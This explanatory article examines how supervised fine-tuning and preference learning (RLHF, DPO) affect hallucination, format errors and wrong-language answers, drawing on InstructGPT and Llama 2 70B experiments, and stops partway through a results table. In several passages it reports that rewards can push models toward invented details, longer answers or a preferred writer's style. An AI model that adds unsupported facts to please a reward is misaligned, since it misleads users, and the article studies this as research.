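# Hallucination, format errors and wrong-language answers in preference-tuned chat models, and whether supervised fine-tuning first prevents them

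## How chat models are trained and where the three faults can enter

A chat model is a language model that answers a user's messages. Its developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then adapt it to conversation (post-training). For most open models (those whose weights anyone can download), post-training has two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, and in preference learning it learns from judgments of which of two answers is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and much-copied version of this sequence, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

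Models that have gone through both steps still show three recurring faults. A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or, when the user has supplied a source text, unsupported by that text. An example is a delivery date that appears in the summary of a letter but not in the letter itself. A format error is an answer whose form breaks the request or that the receiving program cannot read. Ouyang and colleagues give a typical request about form, "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", and an answer in five paragraphs fails it even if every sentence is true. Language confusion is an answer wholly or partly in a language the user did not want, such as an English reply to a question in Turkish.

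Format errors and wrong-language answers are easier to detect than hallucinations. A short script can find a missing bracket or a paragraph in the wrong language, but catching a false date in a biography requires someone who knows the right date or will look it up. This difference matters once human raters, or a model that imitates them, decide which answers the chat model should give more often.

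One possible remedy is to do more SFT, or more careful SFT, before preference learning begins. Whether that can work depends on what each step optimizes.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in ordinary text. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook, *RLHF Book*, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France. A base model may carry on with more questions about capitals, while a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) names Paris.

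SFT uses a dataset of prompts, each with an example answer, and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the example answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $|y|$ the number of tokens. $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ the probabilities the model assigns, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer, so most papers shorten the sum to $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$.

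This is the pretraining loss on different data. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so the model learns to produce answers, not users' questions. They also wrap every conversation in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate user and assistant turns. Much of the visible change early in SFT is in the form of the answers. In an exercise that accompanies the RLHF Book, a base model with one billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed turn markers. After a few hundred training steps on human-written examples, it gives concise answers and stops where it should.

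The loss measures only agreement with the examples, so it has no separate term for truth, format or language. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture from a course on the same subject, shows that minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$ measures how far a distribution $Q$ lies from a distribution $P$, and it is zero only when the two are the same. With the data as $P$ and the model as $Q$, the loss heavily penalizes the model for giving little probability to anything that occurs in the data. A model that imitated the data perfectly would therefore reproduce the flaws of its examples at their original rate, so if one example in fifty broke the requested format, one answer in fifty would too.

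*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT with behavior cloning in robotics, where a learner copies an expert's moves and its errors compound once it drifts into situations the expert never met. During SFT the model always continues from a correct beginning, but in use it continues from its own tokens, so an early mistake, such as a wrong name or an English word in a Turkish answer, becomes part of the text it builds on.

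### The reward model and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), preference learning starts with comparisons. The SFT model writes several answers to a prompt and people say which they prefer. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and every pair within a ranking counted as one comparison. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that assigns each answer a single number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting loss as

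$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, $r_\phi$ is the reward model with weights $\phi$, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the set of comparisons, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference into a probability. A gap of one unit of reward corresponds to a preference of about 73%, and a gap of two units to about 88%.

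This loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so a comparison can mark one answer as worse than the other but can't mark either as wrong. If both answers contain invented facts, training still raises the reward of the preferred one relative to the other. The reward model can also learn only what the raters noticed and agreed on. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high.

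Next the chat model trains against the reward model. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The prompts $x$ come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the model being trained generates the answers $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model at the start of preference learning, normally the SFT model. The logarithm in the second term, averaged over the trained model's own answers, is the KL divergence from the reference model. The second term therefore penalizes drift from the reference model, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

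The early systems maximized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts the penalty. Another network predicts the resulting score. PPO then makes answers that score above the prediction more likely and the others less likely. It limits how much each update can change the model, then repeats the process with new answers.

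Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without the KL penalty the best model would put all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A learned reward adds a practical danger, because it is accurate only for answers like those that people compared. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model trained too hard on such a reward can produce fluent mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer, repeat text, or switch language unexpectedly. At least some cases of the faults can therefore arise during preference learning, in a model that did not have them after SFT.

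### The best possible outcome, and DPO

The objective has an exact solution. Reverse its sign, divide by $\beta$, and the task becomes to bring $\pi_\theta$ as close as possible, in KL divergence, to one particular distribution. The divergence is smallest when the two coincide, so the ideal model is that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

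Here $r$ is whatever reward the training uses, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. The ideal outcome of preference learning is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to that constant. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same solution holds when a program checks the answer and supplies the reward. In practice, PPO-type algorithms only approximate this solution.

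Direct preference optimization (DPO) builds on this result. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and put that expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training:

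$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is positive when the model gives an answer more probability than the reference model does. The other symbols keep their meanings. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Lambert observes in *Lecture 6* that only the gap between the two answers counts, so the probability of the preferred answer can fall. DPO also assumes a sensible starting point. Where no SFT model was available, Rafailov and colleagues made one by ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers.

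### How much a better start is worth

The reweighting formula lets us calculate how much a better SFT model helps. In an invented example, a prompt can be answered in a good format or a bad one, and every answer in a given format earns the same reward. The bad format has a probability of 2% after ordinary SFT and 0.2% after stricter SFT. Ideal preference learning then multiplies the odds of the bad format by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward of the bad format minus that of the good one.

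| Reward gap $\Delta r$ | $\beta$ | Bad format at the end, from 2% | Bad format at the end, from 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (reward favors the bad format) | 0.5 | about 13% | about 1.5% |
| +1 | 0.1 | about 99.8% | about 97.8% |
| 0 (reward indifferent) | any | 2% | 0.2% |
| −1 (reward favors the good format) | 0.5 | about 0.3% | about 0.03% |
| −1 | 0.1 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |

A better start helps under mild optimization, but strong optimization largely overrides it. Suppose the reward favors the bad format by one unit. With $\beta=0.5$ the multiplier is about 7.4, and the model with the stricter start ends with a fault rate below even the 2% at which the ordinary SFT model began. With $\beta=0.1$ the multiplier is about 22,000, and both models end up using the bad format nearly always. Cutting the starting rate tenfold offsets about $2.3\beta$ units of reward, which is 1.16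 units at $\beta=0.5$, more than the one-unit error, but only 0.23 units at $\beta=0.1$. The start determines which format is more common only in a narrow band between these values. At $\beta=0.2$, for example, the bad format ends at about 75% from the ordinary start and 23% from the stricter one.

The row with no reward gap is just as important. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress that two answers with equal reward keep the ratio they had in the reference model, however small $\beta$ is. Preference learning therefore leaves the SFT model's rate for a fault unchanged if the reward doesn't penalize that fault. When the penalty is strong, preference learning removes the fault, and stricter SFT would have added little. The value of better SFT thus depends on how strongly the reward penalizes each fault, so there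 is no reason to expect it to be the same for all three.

A reward gap can also arise when nobody likes the fault. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives an optimum for DPO, assuming that the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently. At this optimum, the reference probability of an answer is multiplied by the ratio of its frequency among preferred answers to its frequency among rejected ones, raised to the power $1/\beta$. The bad format might be twice as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones, perhaps because a stronger model that often uses it wrote most of the preferred answers. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is then $2^{10}$, or 1,024, which raises the format's share from 2% to about 95%.

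Even with a small $\beta$ or no KL penalty, the starting model probably keeps more influence than the formula suggests, though how much more is an empirical question. Lambert reports a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 in one widely used open codebase, and no KL penalty at all in several 2026 recipes for models that work as agents with tools. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward, which differs between systems, and the formula describes an endpoint that actual runs may never reach. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model writes, so a format with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever turn up in the samples, however large its reward. Lambert also cites experiments in which reinforcement learning without any penalty still settled on solutions close to the original model.

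### Four meanings of stricter supervised training

People who recommend stricter supervised training before preference learning may be recommending quite different methods, and evidence for one method is not evidence for the others.

In the simplest sense, "SFT first" means having an SFT stage at all. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes SFT before preference optimization as common practice, adopted for stability and overall performance. In the experiments of *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), DPO without SFT often failed to beat SFT alone on larger models and needed an SFT model to start from. Feng and Yang (2026) report a small counterexample in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, where they trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to recognize paraphrases. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy,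 DPO alone 89.46%, DPO after three passes of SFT 89.77%, and DPO after nine passes 90.05%. But they ran each setting once, and the task was a choice between two labels. Each preference pair set the right label against the wrong one, so DPO received nearly the same information as SFT. The result does not transfer to open-ended chat, where a model without SFT may not even end its answers at the right point.

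A developer can also filter bad examples out of the data or add examples, such as answers in the user's own language, to address a known fault. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples produced a model comparable to much larger ones. The RLHF Book, however, says that later training stages can recover from some noise in the supervised data. The reweighting formula implies that this is true only of noise the reward penalizes.

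The intensity of SFT is a separate choice that covers the number of passes over the data (epochs), the learning rate and the total amount of supervised training. The evidence on it is mixed. InstructGPT's SFT ran for 16 epochs. The model began to overfit after one, as measured by loss on held-out examples, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. General-purpose work has since tended to stop after one or two epochs, according to *From SFT to RL* (2026). In that paper's own experiments, which trained models to find security flaws in code, extensive SFT clearly improved the later DPO model. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of fully open models, reports that further SFT on the preferred answers from its DPO data lowered every score, while DPO on the same answers paired with worse ones raised them.

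Finally, some developers keep a supervised loss running during preference learning. A common form adds to DPO a term for the preferred answer alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, the same loss used in SFT, $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred answer in tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the extra term. This term keeps up the absolute probability of the preferred answer, which can fall under DPO alone. InstructGPT used a similar idea, mixing the pretraining loss into PPO to recover performance lost on standard language tests.

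Adding an SFT stage, cleaning its data and running it longer all change $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the calculation above shows how preference learning can undo that change. Adding a supervised loss during preference learning changes the objective instead, so it applies throughout that training. It can also partly compensate for a weaker starting model. *From SFT to RL* found that ORPO, which merges the supervised and preference losses, depended much less on the preceding SFT than DPO did.

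### Three explanations of the faults

The case for more SFT assumes one of several possible explanations, that the SFT stage was too short or too weak and preference learning therefore started from a model that was still fairly likely to produce the fault. The supervised data may instead have taught the fault, through examples that assert things the model has no knowledge of, break formats or are almost entirely in English. More training on the same data would then make the fault worse. A third possibility is that the preference data or the reward favors the fault or fails to penalize it, so that even a model with little or no sign of the fault after SFT acquires it or keeps what it had.

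Korbak and colleagues draw a distinction that complicates the third explanation. Training can have the wrong target, as when a reward model prefers confident, made-up answers, or the algorithm can approximate the right target badly. If a DPO run lowers the probability of correct answers along with incorrect ones, the fault is in the approximation, and better preference labels alone may not fix it.

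Comparing the same model after SFT and after preference learning helps distinguish these explanations. If a fault is rare after SFT but common after preference learning, it arose in the second stage. A fault that is equally common at both points was already present after SFT, and the reward did not reduce it. Finding out whether SFT was too weak or its examples were bad requires training the SFT model again, once for longer on the same examples and once on better ones.

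## InstructGPT: made-up facts after each training stage

In 2022, OpenAI published an early comparison of how often InstructGPT made up facts after each training stage. Made-up facts became much rarer after SFT and then more common again after RLHF. The model is now of historical interest, and OpenAI never released its weights, but few of the open models that copied its recipe came with hallucination figures for each stage.

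### The stages and the hallucination label

Ouyang and colleagues began with GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts for the SFT stage. The contractors then ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. PPO, the last stage, used 31,000 prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's web interface.

To evaluate the results, contractors graded each answer from 1 to 7 and filled in a list of yes-or-no labels. One label was hallucination, which OpenAI reported for closed-domain tasks such as summarizing an article, where the answer should contain only what the input supports. The contractor needs only the supplied text to check the answer, and marks "yes" for even one invented detail.

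One of the paper's sample prompts asks for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The contractor's example answer is a bare list of nine ingredients. InstructGPT's list includes eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and eight ounces of mushrooms. The recipe gives none of these amounts, but a shopper might well prefer InstructGPT's list to the contractor's.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the web page that announced the models, gives these results by stage:

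| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Language appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

SFT cut GPT-3's hallucination rate by about four fifths, to 7.8%, and the rate after RLHF was more than twice that. The paper's summary of its findings compares only InstructGPT and GPT-3, giving rates of 21% and 41%, and reports that InstructGPT made things up "about half as often". (The web page gives 17.2% for InstructGPT instead of 21%, but both figures are well above the SFT rate.) A reader who sees only that comparison will naturally credit RLHF with the improvement, although all of it came at the SFT stage.

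Contractors judging overall quality across all kinds of prompt nevertheless preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which had also been trained with RLHF, to the largest SFT model 73% of the time.

### Why TruthfulQA gives a different order

On TruthfulQA, SFT made almost no difference and RLHF nearly doubled the score. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The questions have no source text, and a model fails by repeating a popular falsehood, whereas on a closed-domain task it fails by adding something the source text doesn't contain. Training could easily reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

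An answer counts toward the score only if it is both true and informative, so "I have no comment" doesn't count. The SFT score of 0.206 matches the paper's result for the 175-billion-parameter SFT model under a prompt that includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With that prompt, 85.2% of the SFT model's answers were true, compared with 61.0% of InstructGPT's. The SFT model still scored lower because most of its true answers were uninformative, while 31.5% of InstructGPT's answers were both true and informative.

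With a plain question-and-answer prompt, InstructGPT did better on both measures, with 71.2% of its answers true, against 51.5% for the SFT model. The small drop from GPT-3 to SFT shown on the web page also depends on the prompt, since the SFT model scored slightly higher than GPT-3 in the plain format (0.271 to 0.251).

All these scores come from an automatic judge, a version of GPT-3 trained to imitate human ratings. Evans, Lin and Hilton had people rate a random subset of InstructGPT's answers and found that the judge had scored them too high. InstructGPT often hedged, and hedged answers in the judge's training data had tended to be truthful. The hedging may have come from preference learning, since OpenAI had told its contractors to reward epistemic humility. In human evaluations the improvement over GPT-3 was small, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3. In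 an early version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. They changed this to "more often" in the conference version.

### Did RLHF cause the rise?

It probably contributed, but the figures can't settle the matter.

The rise from 7.8% to 17.2% is unlikely to be due to chance alone. About 11.8% of the test prompts were closed-domain, which would be some 380 of the 3,196 in the test set. With that many independent answers per stage, the gap would be about four standard errors, and with only 100 it would still be about two. However, OpenAI had so little data that it pooled the three model sizes for its main results, and a pooled figure can hide a size at which the rate hardly rose.

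A more serious problem is that the two rates come from different lines of training. The 7.8% rate is for a baseline SFT model trained for 16 epochs. PPO started from a different SFT model, trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and OpenAI gave no hallucination rate for that model. If it already invented details in 17% of its closed-domain answers, then reinforcement learning didn't change the rate, and the apparent rise comes from the shorter SFT.

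The InstructGPT results also don't show whether long SFT protects a model during later preference learning, because nobody has reported the result of running PPO on the 16-epoch model. Ouyang and colleagues tried several starting models, with one or two epochs of SFT and with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text. The 10% mix stood out in human quality ratings, but they judged PPO's performance not very sensitive to these choices. This is modest evidence that the starting point matters little, but it covers only a narrow range of starting models and only overall quality.

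Answer length could also explain much of the difference. The contractors' example answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for their own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. On a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model was writing very short or degenerate responses. Evans and colleagues reported that InstructGPT almost always wrote long and complex answers to TruthfulQA. Longer answers have more chances to fail, because an answer fails if it contains even one unsupported detail. If each sentence independently had a 7.8% chance of containing one, one-sentence answers would fail 7.8% of the time and answers 2.3 times as long would fail about 17% of the time.

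Even if longer answers explain the made-up facts, RLHF may still be the underlying cause, since the reward may have made the answers longer. In that case, a developer would want to stop the reward from favoring length, and might gain little from teaching the model more about faithfulness to a source.

The reward may also have encouraged made-up facts. While collecting training data, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, so the reward model learned from people who had reason to prefer the shopping list with amounts. For the final evaluation, OpenAI reversed these priorities.

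The bias in the rankings need not have been large. Going from 7.8% to 17.2% multiplies the odds of a hallucination by about 2.5. InstructGPT's KL penalty had $\beta=0.02$, and at that setting the reweighting formula needs a reward gap of only

$$\Delta r = \beta \ln 2.5 \approx 0.018$$

to produce such a change. A gap of that size corresponds to raters choosing the answer with the invented detail less than 51% of the time. The actual run stopped short of the formula's endpoint and used a modified objective, so the number is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that a preference too slight for anyone to notice in the data could have been enough.

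The drop from 41.4% to 7.8% is easier to interpret. GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, and when it continued a document, its text could easily drift from the source. SFT corrects this directly by training the model on example answers that stick to the supplied text. The result doesn't extend to questions without a source text. For those, SFT can itself teach a model to make things up, a risk that the Llama 2 70B experiments address.

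### The alignment tax and the pretraining mix

RLHF also lowered scores on public benchmarks, which OpenAI calls an alignment tax. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, and the prompts for every benchmark included worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a paragraph, some unanswerable) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
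| DROP (reasoning about figures and events in a paragraph) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

SFT lowered scores by about four or five points on three of the four benchmarks. PPO then lowered scores by a further 14 points on SQuADv2 and by about eight points each on DROP and translation.

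OpenAI's remedy was to keep training on pretraining text during PPO. Writing $J_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ for the reward minus the KL penalty, the objective becomes

$$\max_\theta\; J_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

where $x$ in the second term is a piece of ordinary text from the pretraining data and $\gamma$ sets the weight of that term. OpenAI used $\gamma=27.8$ and eight pretraining examples for every answer sampled in PPO. This is the version it named InstructGPT. The mix hardly changed the contractors' preferences, and it brought SQuADv2 and HellaSwag back to GPT-3's level or above. DROP and translation recovered only in part. Without worked examples in the prompt, SQuADv2 also remained below GPT-3, at 59.9 against 64.3.

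Ouyang and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, which was to raise $\beta$ to hold the model closer to where it started. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining mix and measured drift from GPT-3 itself. Even at $\beta=2$, a hundred times the usual value, DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Contractors' quality ratings were best at a $\beta$ of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

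A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, and few of those resemble the benchmarks. In the reward model's data, which had a similar mix of tasks, only 2.6% of prompts asked questions about a supplied text. The model can stay close to its reference model on advertising copy and short stories while changing a lot on other tasks. This also limits how much stricter SFT can help, because the KL penalty is what usually preserves what SFT taught. Skills that rarely come up in the reinforcement learning prompts may need separate training during that stage.

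The pretraining mix did not solve the hallucination problem. InstructGPT's hallucination rate with the mix was 17.2%, even though its SQuADv2 score had largely recovered. The mix may have increased hallucination. Ouyang and colleagues warn that pretraining text can make undesirable behaviors more likely if it contains them, and GPT-3, which was trained only on such text, had by far the highest rate. On TruthfulQA in the plain format, the largest model's automatic score was 0.752 after PPO alone and 0.689 with the mix.

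### Format and language

There is much less evidence on format errors and wrong-language answers. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3, but its performance dropped when a request combined several constraints or asked for something like a summary in a set number of sentences.

Ouyang and colleagues note that the largest model often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, but they didn't count how often. Their samples include two requests for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. The French request ends with "en français", and InstructGPT wrote the story in French. The Swedish request doesn't name a language, and InstructGPT answered in English, apart from using "groda", the Swedish word for frog, twice. GPT-3 answered the Swedish request in Swedish, but with more writing prompts instead of a story.

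At least 96% of the training data was in English, and OpenAI generally told contractors to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, so the model could learn little about other languages from either the examples or the reward. Without a count for each stage, it is impossible to tell whether the English answers began with SFT or with RLHF, or whether multilingual supervised data like that later used for Command R would have prevented them.

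## Llama 2 70B: supervised answers limited to what the model already knows

InstructGPT's supervised stage sharply reduced made-up facts on tasks that came with a source text. A request for a brief history of coffee has no source text, so the model must answer from what it learned in pretraining. Human-written example answers to such requests may be accurate but contain facts the model never learned. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on such examples makes a model less truthful, and whether a model trained on answers limited to what it already knows keeps its advantage after DPO.

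Their main experiments used the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had received no instruction tuning, so they controlled every later training stage. Their SFT was stricter only in what the examples contained, with no extra stage and the same number of training steps.

### How FActScore counts facts

Most of the results are FActScores, a measure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, designed for long answers. A single verdict on a whole biography is crude, because true and false statements sit side by side, often in the same sentence. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average. FActScore therefore splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every one against a knowledge source, usually Wikipedia. The score of an answer $y$ is

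$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}\left[a \text{ is supported by } C\right]$$

where $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in the answer, $C$ is the knowledge source, and the bracket counts 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. An answer with 20 supported and 30 unsupported facts scores 40%. A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it answers, leaving out refusals.

In the standard test, a model writes biographies of 183 people who differ in nationality, profession and fame. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so later work mostly uses an automatic version in which one language model splits the biography into individual facts and another compares each fact with retrieved passages. Min and colleagues reported an error of under two percentage points for this version.

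FActScore measures precision and ignores how much an answer leaves out. A model that writes three safe sentences can beat one that writes a full and mostly correct page. Accuracy also falls toward the end of a biography and for obscure people: ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. Extra detail about a little-known person is thus likely to lower the score, and the counts of true and false facts are as informative as the percentage. (The original software penalizes answers with fewer than ten facts. Lin and colleagues left this penalty out.)

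### More accurate biographies, less accurate models

Lin and colleagues began with a pilot study on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using only biographies. The pretrained model wrote ten biographies for each of 495 people, then ten more for each with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The second set was much more accurate. The researchers used both sets as training data.

| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | True facts per biography | False facts per biography |
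|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained model with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO toward retrieval-backed biographies, away from the model's own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

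SFT on the more accurate biographies gave the less accurate model, but the difference was only 2.2 points, which is small for one comparison on 183 people. DPO had a far larger effect. When it was trained to prefer retrieval-backed biographies over the model's own, false facts rose by almost half compared with SFT on the retrieval-backed text, and true facts fell slightly. The model had apparently learned to include as much detail as the retrieval-backed biographies without having the retrieved text to draw on.

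Lin and colleagues conclude that training on unfamiliar information encourages hallucination. That may be right, but a later experiment suggests another cause for the DPO collapse, the source of the rejected answers. In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Baichuan1-Chat, a Chinese model that had already been through chat tuning, on short factual questions. It answered 48.2% correctly at the start. DPO that preferred answers written with a reference text and rejected the model's own wrong answers cut accuracy to 18.2%. When the preferred answers were instead GPT-4's correct answers, accuracy fell to 5.4%. With those same preferred answers but rejected answers also from GPT-4, accuracy was 49.1%.

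The gap between 5.4% and 49.1% probably arose because the two answers in each pair came from different sources, so DPO could amplify the preferred writer's style instead of truth, as it amplified the bad format in the first section's example. Unfamiliar facts can't explain the gap, because the preferred facts did not change. The 7B pilot had the same mismatch, so its figure of 23.5 is a good reason to draw both answers from one model but weaker evidence about unknown facts.

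### The 70B method

The main experiment compares two versions of SFT on the same 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. In the ordinary version, the model imitates the best human answer to each prompt. The training data also contains 1,630 grading examples, in which the model scores an answer from 1 to 5, because it will later judge its own answers.

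The revised version replaces about a third of the human answers. The ordinary SFT model first sorted the prompts by whether a reply needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia, labeling 1,013 as factual and 2,187 as not. It put a prompt about the history of coffee in the factual group and one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon in the other. It also wrongly labeled a request to solve a cubic equation as factual.

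For each factual prompt, the researchers gave the pretrained model the five most similar prompts in the collection, along with their human answers, and then sampled ten answers to the new prompt for SFT. The human examples showed the model what form a good answer takes, and the model supplied the facts. Nobody checked the sampled answers for truth, so they could contain errors, but these were errors the pretrained model was already prone to make. Prompts in the other group kept their human answers.

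Each SFT model is then trained with DPO on its own answers. It writes four answers to each of about 20,000 new prompts and grades them, and the best and worst answers to each prompt form a preference pair. The grades cover relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Truth is not a separate criterion, so a well-written false detail is unlikely to lower an answer's grade.

Some runs add factual preference pairs. A separate checker splits each answer into atomic facts, looks up ten Wikipedia passages and computes the share of facts that it judges correct. The answers with the highest and lowest shares form a pair, unless their ordinary grades differ by more than half a point. This gave 3,315 factual pairs for the ordinary SFT model and 4,211 for the revised one, alongside about 18,500 ordinary pairs in each case. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that a similar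 checker can need several minutes for one answer, which is too slow for scoring during reinforcement learning, so it is practical to build the pairs in advance.

### What remained after DPO

Besides the 183 biographies, Lin and colleagues used two broader test sets. Alpaca Fact consists of the 241 factual prompts in AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, and FAVA has 141 knowledge-heavy prompts from several sources. The win rate in the last column is the share of AlpacaEval prompts on which an automatic judge preferred a model's answer to one from the model trained with ordinary SFT and then ordinary DPO.

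| Llama 2 70B | Biographies | True / false facts per biography | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 27.1% |
| Ordinary SFT, then DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 50.0% |
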